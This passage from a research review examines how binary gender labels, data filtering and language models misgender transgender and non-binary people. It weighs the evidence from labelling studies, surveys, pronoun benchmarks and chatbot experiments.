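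The 90% would not carry over to an ordinary forum, because non-binary people wrote 27% of the test comments. If they wrote 20 of every 1,000 comments and the model wrongly called 5% of everyone else's comments non-binary, it would find 18 of the 20 but wrongly label 49 others, so about three in four of its "non-binary" labels would be wrong.

The team also gave 3,000 of the texts to ChatGPT, without any training examples.

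| Share of texts labelled correctly | Men, Reddit | Women, Reddit | Non-binary, Reddit | Men, Tumblr | Women, Tumblr | Non-binary, Tumblr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.8% | 58.4% | 87.8% | 26.2% | 44.6% | 48.2% |
| BERT, trained on Tumblr, then some Reddit | 75.8% | 73.0% | 88.4% | 55.8% | 60.8% | 40.6% |

ChatGPT also scored higher on Reddit (75.7%) than on Tumblr (39.7%). It could not have learned these bloggers' habits, so its result favours the explanation based on topics. The Reddit comments were probably easier because they came from forums about gender.

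These scores are for the 2023 version of ChatGPT, and current models are much stronger. A better model may notice subtler clues to gender, but some texts contain none. The newer gpt-4o-mini still made many mistakes when Doan and colleagues hid the revealing words.

### When labels train the next program

A keyword rule's mistakes can spread beyond the people it labelled if someone trains a program on the results, as Emmery and colleagues did in their Twitter study. Jagfeld and colleagues went a step further and applied a program trained on another team's labels to a new group of people, in four steps:

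1. The RedDust rules of Tigunova and colleagues labelled Reddit users as male or female.
2. Jagfeld and colleagues trained a program to predict these labels from up to 100 of a user's most recent posts.
3. They ran the program on the 19,685 users who had reported a bipolar diagnosis, skipping anyone with fewer than ten posts.
4. They combined the results. A user got the username program's label if there was one, then the label from a tag, and otherwise the language program's guess.

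This was reasonable because tags gave a gender for only 12% of the users, and people who state their gender may differ from those who don't.

| Method | Accuracy on test users | Test users labelled | All users labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Username program | 100% | 12% | 10.9% |
| Tags such as "[17f]" | 97.9% | 94% | 11.9% |
| Language program | 84.2% | 95% | 66.0% |
| All three combined | 97.0% | 100% | 71.5% |

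The 97.0% accuracy is too high for the whole dataset. Jagfeld and colleagues chose the test users from people whose age or gender a tag had already revealed, so the combined method could nearly always use a username or a tag. Among all users, it had to rely on the language program for at least two-thirds of its labels. Weighting the three accuracy scores by how often each method supplies the label gives about 89%. At that accuracy, about 1,600 of the roughly 14,100 labelled users would have the wrong gender label, compared with about 420 at 97%. The true number of errors could be higher, because the language program's 84.2% accuracy was also measured on users who state their age or gender.

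Jagfeld and colleagues used the labels to estimate that 52% of the users were feminine. The accuracy of that estimate depends on which users were mislabeled. If men and women were equally likely to be mislabeled, the true share would be 52.6%. If all the mislabeled users were men labeled as feminine, it would be about 41%.

A keyword rule should leave most non-binary users without a label, but the language program gives one of its two answers to nearly anyone with enough posts. If 2% of the 19,685 users were non-binary and the methods labelled them as often as everyone else, labelling by tags alone would misgender about 47 of them and the combined method about 280. Most of the extra 230 or so would never have mentioned being male or female in a tag.

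Jagfeld and colleagues' version of the program matched the labels of 84.9% of RedDust's own test users, but those labels came from the same keyword rules, so testing it on more RedDust users would not reveal the problem.

Jagfeld and colleagues reduce the risk to individuals by using the labels only for group totals, and share the labels only with researchers who justify a need for them. They also point out that software able to recognise transgender and non-binary people would raise its own ethical problems, because these groups often face stigma.

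## What people report about being mislabelled

Counting wrong labels does not show whether they harm anyone. Robin does not know about the "female" label in a researcher's file, and might feel hurt, annoyed or indifferent on finding out. The closest evidence comes from surveys and interviews with transgender and non-binary people, mostly about social media platforms, cameras, chatbots and pronouns.

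### Errors that people had experienced

In 2020 Twitter inferred its users' gender from their activity, and users could find the result several menus deep in their settings. For *A little bird told me your gender* (2021), Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues advertised a survey in a tweet and collected 109 responses over four days in May 2020. The five questions covered sexual orientation, gender identity, pronouns, whether the person had ever told Twitter their gender, and whether the gender in their settings was correct.

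Twitter had the wrong gender for 21 of the 109 people, or 19%.

| Respondents | Number | Wrong gender |
|---|---|---|
| Straight women | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Straight men | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| Gay men | 24 | 6 (25%) |
| Bisexual women and men | 9 | 2 (22%) |
| Non-binary people | 4 | 3 (75%) |
| Other women and men | 10 | 2 (20%) |

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues predicted that Twitter would label gay men as female more often than straight men, and they consider the prediction confirmed. Their sample is too small to confirm it, because even if Twitter were equally accurate for both groups, about one sample in seven would show a gap at least this big.

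The 19% error rate also covers both people whose gender Twitter had inferred and people who had supplied it. Sixteen respondents said they had told Twitter their gender, and Twitter's label was correct for 15 of them. Without those 16, the error rate is 20 out of 93, or 22%. The rate for inferred genders could be higher, because 61% of respondents did not know whether they had told Twitter, and some of them probably had.

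Hossain, Dev and Singh (2024), in *MisgenderMender*, asked 33 American adults about their experiences of misgendering in text, but not how they felt about it. All of them either were not cisgender or had at some point changed the words they use for their gender. The survey recruited them through social media, Queer in AI and the International Society of Non-binary Scientists. Most had experienced misgendering on social media, and about a quarter had experienced it in AI-written text.

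For *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), Gaba, Wall and colleagues interviewed 25 ChatGPT users in 2024, nine of them non-binary or transgender. They recruited most through university emails, Slack workspaces and X. One participant with an androgynous name said that ChatGPT kept replacing it with women's names. Another said that its tone became passive-aggressive once it recognised that they were non-binary. The name changes could be checked in the chat log, but the change in tone is the participant's impression.

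Gaba and colleagues then showed participants short stories that the free version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had written about a man, a woman, a non-binary person or just "a person". Several non-binary and transgender participants found the stories about non-binary characters condescending or stereotypical, and one said they turned a person into "an object of struggle". Some men and women also objected that the stories were almost entirely about the character's gender, though two men saw nothing wrong with them. Current models are far more capable than GPT-3.5, so their stories may not provoke the same reactions.

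For *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018), Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 transgender people, many of them also non-binary. Three said that strangers never got their gender right. Another described wearing longer clothes or leaning forward to hide their chest, and called the effort exhausting. Several found life online easier, because they could choose their own picture and name. Two of the 13 objected to online forms that offered only male and female.

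### Harms that people expected

Hamidi and colleagues mainly studied automatic gender recognition, software that guesses a person's gender from their face, body or voice. They recruited 13 people through Facebook groups, personal contacts and fliers in community centres, and interviewed them by phone for about 85 minutes on average. Three of the participants worked in technology. The researchers described uses in marketing, security and robotics, then asked people to imagine the software getting their gender right or wrong.

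None of the 13 could think of a benefit for the people whose gender the software would guess. They disagreed about how its mistakes would compare with a person's:

- Seven expected a machine's mistake to be worse. Some said that you can correct a person, and others that a computer's verdict would feel more objective.
- Three expected it to be about the same, for instance because people design the software.
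- Three expected it to be better. A trans woman who worked in technology said she would think, "Oh, this machine is stupid."

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues cite this study as evidence that many people find misgendering by a machine more harmful than misgendering by a person. But the interviewees were reacting to scenarios, so the evidence is seven people's predictions of how they would feel.

Dev and colleagues also asked mainly about potential harms. They advertised an unpaid survey on social media and mailing lists, and 19 non-binary people who were familiar with AI responded. Eight were researchers, six were software engineers, and all but two of the 19 were white.

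The respondents tried three language tools: named entity recognition, which finds the names of people, places and organisations in a text; coreference resolution, which works out which words refer to the same person or thing; and Google Translate. For each one, they said whether they could think of a bad outcome for non-binary people, then rated its representational and allocational harm from 1 ("no impact on lives") to 5 ("significantly hinders lives"). Some skipped the ratings.

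| Tool | Could think of a bad outcome | Rated representational harm 4 or 5 | Rated allocational harm 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entity recognition | 16 of 19 | 4 of 17 | 6 of 16 |
| Coreference resolution | 16 of 19 | 9 of 17 | 7 of 14 |
| Machine translation | 17 of 19 | 11 of 17 | 8 of 15 |

Respondents saw some of the failures themselves. For example, in a text about a footballer called Alice Smith, the coreference tool took "they" to mean the team. The most serious harms were hypothetical and depended on how organisations might use such tools. A hiring system could reject a person because it did not recognise their name, or someone could be refused a visa because their evidence was mistranslated.

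Some respondents said that developers may discard non-binary people's data as "outliers" or never sample it, and that annotators may have no label for them. One said that any model that tries to classify gender contributes to erasure, and that treating "nonbinary" as a distinct third gender does too. Some of these respondents may have seen such decisions in their own work, but Dev and colleagues' summary does not separate what people had witnessed from what they suspected.

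More than three-quarters of the people Hossain and colleagues surveyed wanted software to detect misgendering automatically. This would require a record of each person's pronouns and other gendered terms, and some respondents worried that keeping one would mean treating gender as fixed or outing people who had not told others. The researchers therefore built their own dataset only from text about 30 public figures who had been open about their gender.

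### What small samples can establish

One credible account of ChatGPT replacing a participant's name with women's names is enough to show that it can misgender people in this way, however few people Gaba and colleagues interviewed. Interviews can also show why people mind and how their reasons differ. If Hamidi and colleagues had only surveyed their participants on whether a machine's mistake would be harmful, they would have missed the disagreement among the participants.

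The same interviews are a poor guide to how many people hold each view. Even if the 13 had been a random sample of transgender people, the share who expected a machine's mistake to be worse could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 77%. None of the 13 saw a benefit, but that doesn't mean hardly anyone would. If one transgender person in ten did, a random sample of 13 would have about a 25% chance of including none.

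A bigger problem is that these samples were not random, which a larger sample recruited in the same way would not fix. Suppose Twitter had the wrong gender for 10% of its users, and a tweet about a gender survey reached 1,000 people. If 20% of the misgendered users responded but only 10% of the others did, there would be 20 responses from misgendered users and 90 from the others. The measured error rate would then be 18%, almost the same as Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues' 19%.

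Self-selection could also make the harm look smaller than it is, because people who find misgendering painful may avoid surveys about it, and people who have left a platform because of it would not see the invitation. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably over-represents LGBTQ people; only 62 of the 109 respondents were straight.

### Misgendering and distress

Mental health studies have larger samples and use standard questionnaires, but they mostly measure misgendering by other people. The most detailed evidence about timing comes from a diary study, *Frequency and mental health consequences of microaggressions experienced in the day-to-day lives* (Doyle, Georgiev and colleagues, 2024), which followed 39 transgender and gender-diverse people in the UK, mostly white and non-binary, for ten days. Each evening they reported in an app which of 13 kinds of slight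 they had experienced and how they had felt that day.

Participants reported that someone had used the wrong pronouns for them on 34% of days, and 72% reported it at least once. On days with more such incidents, the same person also reported more gender dysphoria, which is distress at a mismatch between one's gender and one's body or how others see it. Each of the two kinds of pronoun incident on the checklist was associated with an increase of about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. The incidents had no clear same-day link with depression or anxiety.

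Comparing each person with themselves on other days rules out some explanations, such as more anxious people being misgendered more often. It does not show which came first, because someone who already feels dysphoric may be more likely to notice or remember a wrong pronoun. The result is also one of 40 associations that Doyle and colleagues tested between particular kinds of slight and wellbeing. They marked four as statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about two. When they combined all the slights, they found no effect on how people felt the next day.

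*Associations between misgendering, invalidation, pride, community connectedness, and trauma among nonbinary adults* (2024) reports that, among 610 non-binary people surveyed in the United States and Canada, those who were misgendered more had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

Campus Safety's *Transgender Youth Suicide Attempts Decrease When Pronouns Are Respected* (2025) reports a survey by the Trevor Project, a suicide prevention charity, of 12,174 transgender and non-binary Americans aged 13 to 24. Among those whose pronouns people respected, 11% had attempted suicide in the past year, compared with 17% of the others. Their odds of an attempt were about 40% lower than the others', or 31% lower after the researchers controlled for demographic and other factors.

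The survey compared different young people at one time, so it doesn't support the headline's word "decrease". Families who use a young person's pronouns probably also support them in other ways, and the controls may not capture all of that support. Causation could also run partly the other way, if distress makes it harder to ask others to use the right pronouns.

Following the same people over time can help to separate these explanations. Palo Alto University's *The Psychological Impact of Gender Nonaffirmation* summarises a study that surveyed 454 transgender people in England twice, 12 months apart. It found that people whose gender others did not affirm felt less competent, which was in turn associated with slightly more depression and stress. With only two surveys, the researchers could not observe nonaffirmation, lower feelings of competence, and greater depression and stress in sequence.

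Together, these studies make it likely that repeated misgendering by other people contributes to distress. The size of the effect is uncertain and may depend on who does the misgendering and how often.

### A dataset its subjects never see

All of these studies measure only incidents that people noticed. If a colleague called one of Doyle and colleagues' participants "he" behind their back, the participant could not record it in the diary. People usually don't see how research files label them either, so the evidence on distress gives little reason to think that Robin suffers while the label stays unseen.

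That could change if Robin found out. Twitter's hidden labels are the closest parallel, and one man who discussed the survey on Twitter was surprised to learn that it had labelled him female. Some respondents may have first seen their label through the survey. Robin would also have less power than a Twitter user to change the label, because a corrected dataset would not replace the copies other researchers had already downloaded. Hamidi and colleagues' interviewees said one reason to tolerate human mistakes was the chance to correct the person, and people cannot correct a label they don't know about.

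People can also object to a correct label. Hamidi and colleagues mention a face recognition dataset that researchers made from transgender people's online videos without their knowledge or consent. The people in it had good reason to object even though the researchers had correctly identified them as transgender. Several interviewees similarly objected to gender recognition software because they expected it to classify people without asking them. A more accurate keyword rule would not address this objection, because it would still classify people without asking them.

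Other harms can occur even if the people mislabelled never find out. A researcher who publishes findings about "men" and "women" from such a file may describe non-binary people wrongly or leave them out, and a program trained on the file may repeat the mistake. A label could also expose someone if another person connected it to their real name. The first two harms would affect non-binary people in general, including those whose posts are not in the dataset. Deleting Robin's row would remove one wrong label but also leave one fewer non-binary person in the data, which is what Dev and colleagues' respondents meant by discarding "outliers".

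To measure the harm to the people in a dataset, researchers could contact some of them, show them their labels, and compare the reactions of people who were labelled correctly with those of people who were mislabelled. People who reply to a stranger's message about their gender would again be a self-selected group. The study might also upset people who would otherwise never have known about the label.

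## What happens to models built on binary or incomplete data

Wrong or missing labels can also affect people through the models that developers train on the data. Researchers have mostly tested the steps from dataset to model one at a time. By changing the data and retraining the model, they can show that the data caused a result. If they study only a finished model or only the data, they can find patterns, but these may have other causes.

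### A language model that uses gender labels

Welch and colleagues labelled Reddit users in order to build language models that adapt to groups of people. A language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. If the model gave the N words of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

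PP = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gives the three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had chosen among four equally likely words each time.

Welch and colleagues trained a small model on 50,000 posts. Some versions gave each word a general embedding and extra ones for the writer's age, gender, location and religion, which capture differences in how groups use the word. In men's posts the nearest neighbours of "blush" include "smile" and "chortle", while in women's posts they include "eyeshadow" and "bronzer". If Robin wrote that a compliment had made them blush, the model would use the women's embedding, which is close to words for makeup, because the keyword rule had labelled Robin female.

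| Gender label | Perplexity without demographic embeddings | Perplexity with all four kinds | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 113.5 | 109.2 | 3.8% |
| Female | 100.9 | 97.8 | 3.1% |
| Unknown | 122.3 | 118.5 | 3.1% |

The model predicted every group's posts better with the extra embeddings. It predicted women's posts best, although most of the labelled users were men, so the group with the most data does not always get the best predictions. The group labelled "unknown" had the worst scores both with and without the extra embeddings.

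Welch and colleagues ran an experiment in which they changed what the model received and measured the result. But the table combines four attributes, so it doesn't show how much gender contributed. In a separate test on the whole sample, adding only gender cut perplexity from 116.0 to 109.4. Adding only age gave the same 109.4. Adding only location gave 109.7, even though location was unknown for 83% of the users, who therefore shared a single set of "unknown" location embeddings.

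This suggests that part of the gain comes from something other than knowing who the writer is. A larger model without the extra embeddings scored 115.8, so size alone does not explain the gain. The main comparison does not include a version trained with randomly shuffled gender labels, which would show how much the correct labels matter.

### Why "unknown" cannot stand in for non-binary

The "unknown" group probably consists mostly of men and women whose gender the rule did not find, and some transgender and non-binary users are in the other two groups. The score for "unknown" is therefore probably a poor estimate of the score for people whom a binary label leaves out.

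Even a large effect on non-binary users could be hard to see in such a mixture. Suppose non-binary people wrote 3% of the words in the "unknown" group, and the model's perplexity was twice as high on their posts as on the rest of the group's. If its perplexity on the other posts was 122.3, its perplexity on the whole group would be only 124.9.

The improvement for "unknown" is just as hard to interpret. Welch and colleagues suggest that the label itself may be informative, because people who do not mention their gender may write differently from those who do, and writers who name a category outside the model's list do not belong to the listed ones. Either effect would lower the group's perplexity without showing that the model handles non-binary people's writing well.

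Even a small group can provide enough data to model. Christians wrote much more of the data than Muslims, but perplexity started lower for Muslim users (112.7 against 116.5) and fell to 108.5 with the extra embeddings. Welch and colleagues did not create embeddings for non-binary users, so their results don't show whether these would have helped.

### Rare words in old models

Most language models are trained on web text that isn't labeled with the writer's gender, so binary labels cannot affect them directly. The models can still learn little about non-binary people if the text rarely mentions them.

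In 2021, Dev and colleagues tested the effects of binary or incomplete data on two older kinds of model. GloVe represents each word with a fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, while BERT's representation of a word changes with the sentence. Dev and colleagues first counted pronouns in the English Wikipedia, which then had about 4.5 billion words and other tokens. They looked up each pronoun's nearest neighbours in GloVe, then gave BERT pairs of sentences about a person and had it fill in the missing pronoun at the start of the second. In one pair, Alex goes to the hospital for "their" appointment. They repeated the BERT test with 919 names not strongly associated with men or women.

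| Pronoun | Mentions in Wikipedia | Three nearest words in GloVe | How often BERT chose it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| He | Over 15 million | "his", "man", "himself" | 86.1% |
| She | 4.8 million | "her", "woman", "herself" | 78.5% |
| They | 4.9 million | "their", "them", "but" | 52.1% |
| Xe | 4,500 | "xa", "gtx", "xf" | 0% |
| Ze | 7,400 | "ya", "gan", "zo" | 0% |

"Xe" makes up about one in a million words, and most of those uses are the name of an organisation. "Ze" mostly appears as a Polish word. GloVe therefore had almost no examples of either word referring to a person. BERT's vocabulary has no entry for either word, and Dev and colleagues attribute its two zeros to this.

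The result for "they" needs another explanation, because "they" appears slightly more often than "she" in Wikipedia. Most of these uses are plural, so a model learns little from them about "they" as a pronoun for one person. To test this, Dev and colleagues trained BERT to tell singular from plural pronouns. It recognised 83.3% of the plural uses of "they" in a new set of sentences when the singular training examples used "he", and 67.7% when those examples used "they".

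Grammar may also have lowered the score for "they". The template in the paper has "was" after the gap, which fits "he" and "she" but not "they". If Dev and colleagues did not change it to "were" for "they", even a model that interpreted the first sentence correctly might have been less likely to predict "they".

Dev and colleagues also compared how close words were to pleasant and unpleasant terms in GloVe. Their score is 0 if two groups of words have the same associations. It was 0.916 when they compared words like "male" and "female" with words like "transman" and "genderqueer", and the second group was closer to the unpleasant terms. The nearest neighbours of "transman" included "dishonest" and "careless". A rare word's vector depends on very few sentences, so a handful of hostile ones could have a large effect.

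These results are consistent with the idea that scarce or hostile text produces poor representations, but they do not establish it, because Dev and colleagues did not train a second model on text with more singular "they" or "xe" for comparison. The models they tested are also now far out of date.

### What filters remove before training

Before training, developers remove pages that look offensive, badly written or repetitive, and this filtering can make rare subjects rarer. A well-known example is C4, a collection of English web pages whose makers deleted every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words that includes "sex". The list was originally written to stop a search engine from suggesting offensive searches.

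*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) compares C4 with a version that skipped this filtering step. It measures how often each of 22 text patterns for identities appears on deleted pages, relative to chance. Sexual orientations, including "lesbian", "gay" and "heterosexual", were the most likely to be removed, above racial and ethnic identities. Among random samples of 50 deleted pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

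The filter removed harmless pages, but most of the sampled pages were the kind its makers wanted to remove. The high rate for "heterosexual" also suggests that the filter responds to talk about sexuality in general. The researchers studied pages that mention these groups because they considered identifying who had written each page infeasible and ethically questionable. They predict that models trained on the filtered text will work poorly for people with minority identities, but they did not train a model to test this.

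Self-descriptions can show whose writing a data filter removes. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and trained a model to find the roles that people gave themselves, such as "designer" or "mother". They then ran ten filters on another page from each site. A filter that favours text resembling Wikipedia removed about a fifth of the pages by people who called themselves "momma" or "mama" when it was set to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages. The cause could be the subject or style of their blogs.

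*AboutMe* cannot support claims about LGBTQ+ people. Lucy and colleagues chose not to measure gender, because people state it less often on websites' "about" pages and the risk of error is high. They found only about 21 websites whose "about" page mostly used newer pronouns such as "xe". They also warn that their software probably mishandled sites by non-binary people, because it used common pronouns to distinguish individuals from organisations.

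The clearest evidence of LGBTQ+ material being filtered out comes from data that pairs images with captions. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) examined a filter that kept the best-matching 30% of 12.8 billion pairs, using CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption matches an image. The filter excluded pairs related to LGBTQ+ identity at a higher rate, and some groups that were already rare in the data lost a larger share of their pairs than common ones. For example, if a group made up 1% of the data and the filter kept 20% of its pairs but 30% of all pairs, the group's share would fall to 0.67%.

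Hong and colleagues inferred these groups from the captions, images and websites, so errors in their labels could affect the comparison. They too studied only the filter, not the models trained on its output.

### An audit with only men and women

Binary labels can also hide what a filter does. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on web pages from August 2024. They found people's names in the text, looked them up in a database of 10.8 million people, and counted how many mentions each filter would remove.

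| Filter | Mentions of Western men removed | Mentions of Western women removed |
|---|---|---|
| The word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| A program that detects profanity | 0.21% | 0.89% |
| A program that detects toxic text | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% |
| Similarity to web pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% |

The filters for harmful text removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men, and the quality filters did the reverse. The same pattern held for people from formerly colonised countries and minorities. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most, but the quality filters remove far more text. Women made up about 21.5% of mentions before filtering, 21.2% after the C4 word list and 24.7% after the Reddit-based filter.

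The audit combines two genders with two kinds of origin to form four groups, none of which fits a non-binary person named in the text. If one of the filters removed most mentions of non-binary people, the table would look the same. This effect on the audit is easier to establish than any effect on a trained model, because it follows from the categories alone.

Longpre and colleagues found in a 2024 experiment, cited by Stranisci and Hardmeier, that filtering toxic text out of the training data made models worse at recognising it. Unlike the studies of LGBTQ+ text, this experiment varied the training data, but it did not measure how well the models handled text by or about transgender or non-binary people. Repeating it for current commercial models would be difficult because developers increasingly keep the details of their filters private, according to Stranisci and Hardmeier's review of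 55 technical reports.

### Testing whether models use the right pronoun

In 2023 two new datasets made it easier to test language models for misgendering. MISGENDERED gives a person's pronouns, such as "xe/xem/xyrs" for someone called Aamari, and has the model choose the missing pronoun in a later sentence about that person. TANGO instead has the model continue a text that already uses the person's pronoun, such as a sentence about an actor called Casey and "their" roles.

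With the first dataset, researchers check which of several pronouns the model gives the highest probability, while with the second they read what it writes. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, checked whether the two methods give the same answer. They converted both datasets, and a third called RUFF, so that they could apply each method to every example, then tested six openly available models from the Llama, OLMo and Mixtral families.

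The methods disagreed in 20.2% of cases overall and in 24.2% of cases where the correct pronoun was "xe". Agreement in the other 80% could be due to chance. If each method counted 90% of answers as correct and their errors were unrelated, they would agree 82% of the time. Subramonian and colleagues therefore also calculated a correlation, which is 0 for unrelated results and 1 for perfect agreement. It was close to 0 on MISGENDERED for every model and pronoun, and ranged from about 0.40 to 0.76 on TANGO.

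One reason for the gap is that a model writing freely can avoid pronouns by repeating the person's name, while a model asked to choose among "he", "she", "they" and "xe" must pick one. Two of the researchers read 2,400 of the models' texts and found that the models often avoided pronouns. Llama's largest version, for example, did this for people who use "xe" but used the other pronouns correctly.

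The usual automatic check also covers only the first pronoun in a text. It misses a wrong pronoun later on, and it counts an error if the first pronoun refers to someone else. Neither method catches gendered nouns. Some models wrote that Elizabeth was a girl after they were told that Elizabeth's pronouns were "he/him".

High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that a model would not misgender someone in ordinary use. Low scores from older models are also a poor guide to how newer ones perform. The larger Mixtral model chose "xe" correctly every time in the multiple-choice version of MISGENDERED, whereas BERT never did in Dev and colleagues' test. The tests differ, and MISGENDERED states the pronouns, but Mixtral's result shows that a model can follow a stated pronoun that is rare in its training text.

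### When models rewrite a text

*ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots misgender people when rewriting text, because users often ask them to rewrite or summarise. The researchers paid 100 English speakers from Ireland, India and the United States to write 640 short texts about a person. The texts varied the person's name, job, title or family role, and used "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun. In April 2025 the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite each text, once as journalism and once as humour.

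The models gave the wrong gender in fewer than 5% of texts that used "he" or "she", but they often added a gender when the text used "they" or no pronoun. They followed stereotypes, for example using "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor, and used "he" more often than "she" when the job suggested neither. In one text, a model called a social worker with no stated gender a "nice lady".

Some of these errors are debatable. GPT-4o changed "they" to "she" in a text about a "Mrs. Thompson". Kotek and colleagues count this as misgendering because the writer had chosen "they", although the title "Mrs." gives a reader some reason to expect "she". Other changes are plainly wrong. When a text said "they seem fine" about a neighbour called Mr. Jackson, Gemini replaced him with a family, "the Jacksons". Dev and colleagues had found the same confusion between singular and plural "they" in BERT.

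The models also assigned genders to the writers. One writer was called "he" after describing a trip to the barber. Another announced an upcoming marriage to Kelsey and looked forward to calling her "my wife", and in Gemini's version the writer becomes "an honest man". These errors and a few similar ones affected 2.2% of the data. They are similar to a reader guessing that Robin is a man because Robin lifts weights.

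Kotek and colleagues controlled the texts, so they can show that removing "he" or "she" leads a model to add a gender. They did not vary the training data, so the additions could come from stereotypes in web text, later training to make the models helpful, or the prompts, since a news story about an unnamed person often needs a pronoun. Companies have replaced both models with much stronger ones, which may make fewer of these errors.

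### Chatbots that infer a user's gender

A chatbot can also infer traits of its user. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández simulated conversations with Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, three small, openly available models. The simulated user said hello, then asked six questions about food, drinks, hobbies or the jokes their friends made. Some conversations had neutral topics, and others had stereotypically male or female ones, such as beer or clothing design.

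Neplenbroek and colleagues tested in two ways whether models infer a user's gender. They trained a probe, a simple program that predicts the gender represented in a model's internal numbers. They also asked the models questions whose answers depend on the user's gender. One asked directly, "What is my gender?" Others were indirect, such as requests for a social media bio with pronouns or advice on what to wear to a black-tie wedding.

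If users had not given a gender, no model named one when asked directly. But after conversations about stereotypically female topics, the probe classified Gemma's user as female 93% of the time, compared with 36% after neutral topics. When answering the indirect questions, Gemma treated the user as a woman 40% of the time, up from 20%. The effect on the other two models' answers was much smaller. Asking a chatbot whether it has assumed a gender is therefore a poor way to find out.

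In another set of conversations, the user began by stating a gender and then talked about topics associated with a different one. The table shows how often the models' answers after six questions named only the gender the user stated.

| User's stated gender | Topics | Gemma, direct | Gemma, indirect | Llama, direct | Llama, indirect | OLMo, direct | OLMo, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
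| Woman | Male | 4% | 41% | 98% | 54% | 0% | 26% |
| Man | Female | 7% | 46% | 81% | 63% | 0% | 32% |
| Non-binary | Female | 22% | 31% | 0% | 69% | 12% | 60% |
| Non-binary | Male | 22% | 27% | 0% | 69% | 23% | 61% |

A model can score low without misgendering anyone, by refusing to answer or leaving gender out. Llama never answered the direct question with only "non-binary", but it did not name the stereotyped gender either. Its indirect answers used the right identity for non-binary users 69% of the time, more often than for women or men. OLMo's indirect answers were also right more often for non-binary users.

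Gemma did worst. With neutral topics, 57% of its indirect answers respected a non-binary identity, but this fell to 31% or 27% with stereotyped topics. About a quarter of its answers instead used the gender the topics suggested. The probe showed the same change inside the model. After stereotypically female topics, it classified users who had said they were non-binary as female 60% of the time and as non-binary 37%.

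Three models built from broadly similar web text treated a stated non-binary identity quite differently. The scarcity of non-binary people in the training data cannot fully explain this, but the models also differ in their data, later training and size, and the study cannot separate these effects. Because the study varied the conversation, it does show that stereotyped topics changed the models' answers. However, it used templates and could not find any topics stereotypically linked to non-binary people.

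Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried to correct the error. They added the probe's numbers for the stated gender to the model's internal ones to push it towards what the user had said. The models then named the stated gender much more often, though too strong a push produced answers that contained only the group's name. When the user had not stated a gender, pushing a model towards "no information" generally failed to stop the indirect answers from mentioning the stereotyped group.

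A wrong inference about a user's gender matters more if it changes the quality of the answers. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model gave longer and more detailed answers to users it inferred to be men than to those it inferred to be women.

Models that take speech as input can also infer gender from the user's voice. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) gave such models health and shopping questions with two equally suitable answers, one specific to women and one to men. When the text stated the user's gender, the models nearly always chose the matching answer. When they had only the voice, they were much more accurate for women than for men. The models also chose the women's answer more often when they had no information about gender, so much of their apparent success with women came from defaulting to that answer.

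This default is the opposite of the "he" that Kotek and colleagues found for ambiguous jobs. A model can lean towards men in one task and women in another, and a single test of gender bias would miss this.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies isolates the effect of binary labels. Welch and colleagues varied whether their model had demographic information, but not how many genders the labels allowed. The research on web text, pronouns and chatbots does not involve labelled training data. Jaiswal and colleagues came closer with a BERT model that has a non-binary class, but they compared it with commercial tools that also differed in other ways.

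Researchers could use Welch and colleagues' method to test directly whether the choice of gender labels worsens predictions for non-binary writers, and by how much. They would search the Reddit posts for people who had written "I'm non-binary" and check the matches by hand. They would then train the same model four times: with the existing labels, with an added set of embeddings for non-binary writers, with no gender labels, and with shuffled labels. They would test each version on new posts by the non-binary writers. Welch and colleagues have released their code, but licensing rules prevent them from sharing the posts, so researchers would have to download the data again.

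Testing the effects of missing text would need a different design, because the people affected have no labels. Developers could train two copies of a small model, one on filtered web pages and one with the harmless LGBTQ+ pages put back, and run the same pronoun and chatbot tests on both. OLMo would be a practical choice because its training data is public. If the filtered copy did worse, that would be the first direct evidence in this chain that removing such pages makes a model worse at respecting a person's stated gender.

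## Arguments for and against two-category gender labels

Until someone runs such a comparison, researchers have to choose labels without knowing how much the choice affects a model. Those who keep two categories usually cite sample size, and some governments want the gender column to record sex. Critics object that most studies never define gender, or that only the person concerned can supply the label.

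### Two groups that cover almost everyone

Pew estimates that 1.6% of American adults are transgender or non-binary. Some of them are transgender men and women, whom two labels can describe correctly. Two labels therefore fit nearly everyone in a general sample, and they match the labels in most existing datasets.

The labels can also reveal a gap when some of them are wrong. Suppose a website removes 30% of men's posts and 20% of women's. If 5% of the people in each labelled group belong in the other one, the measured rates are 29.5% and 20.5%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 9. If instead 1% of the people in each labelled group are non-binary and the site removes half of their posts, the gap shrinks only to 9.9 points.

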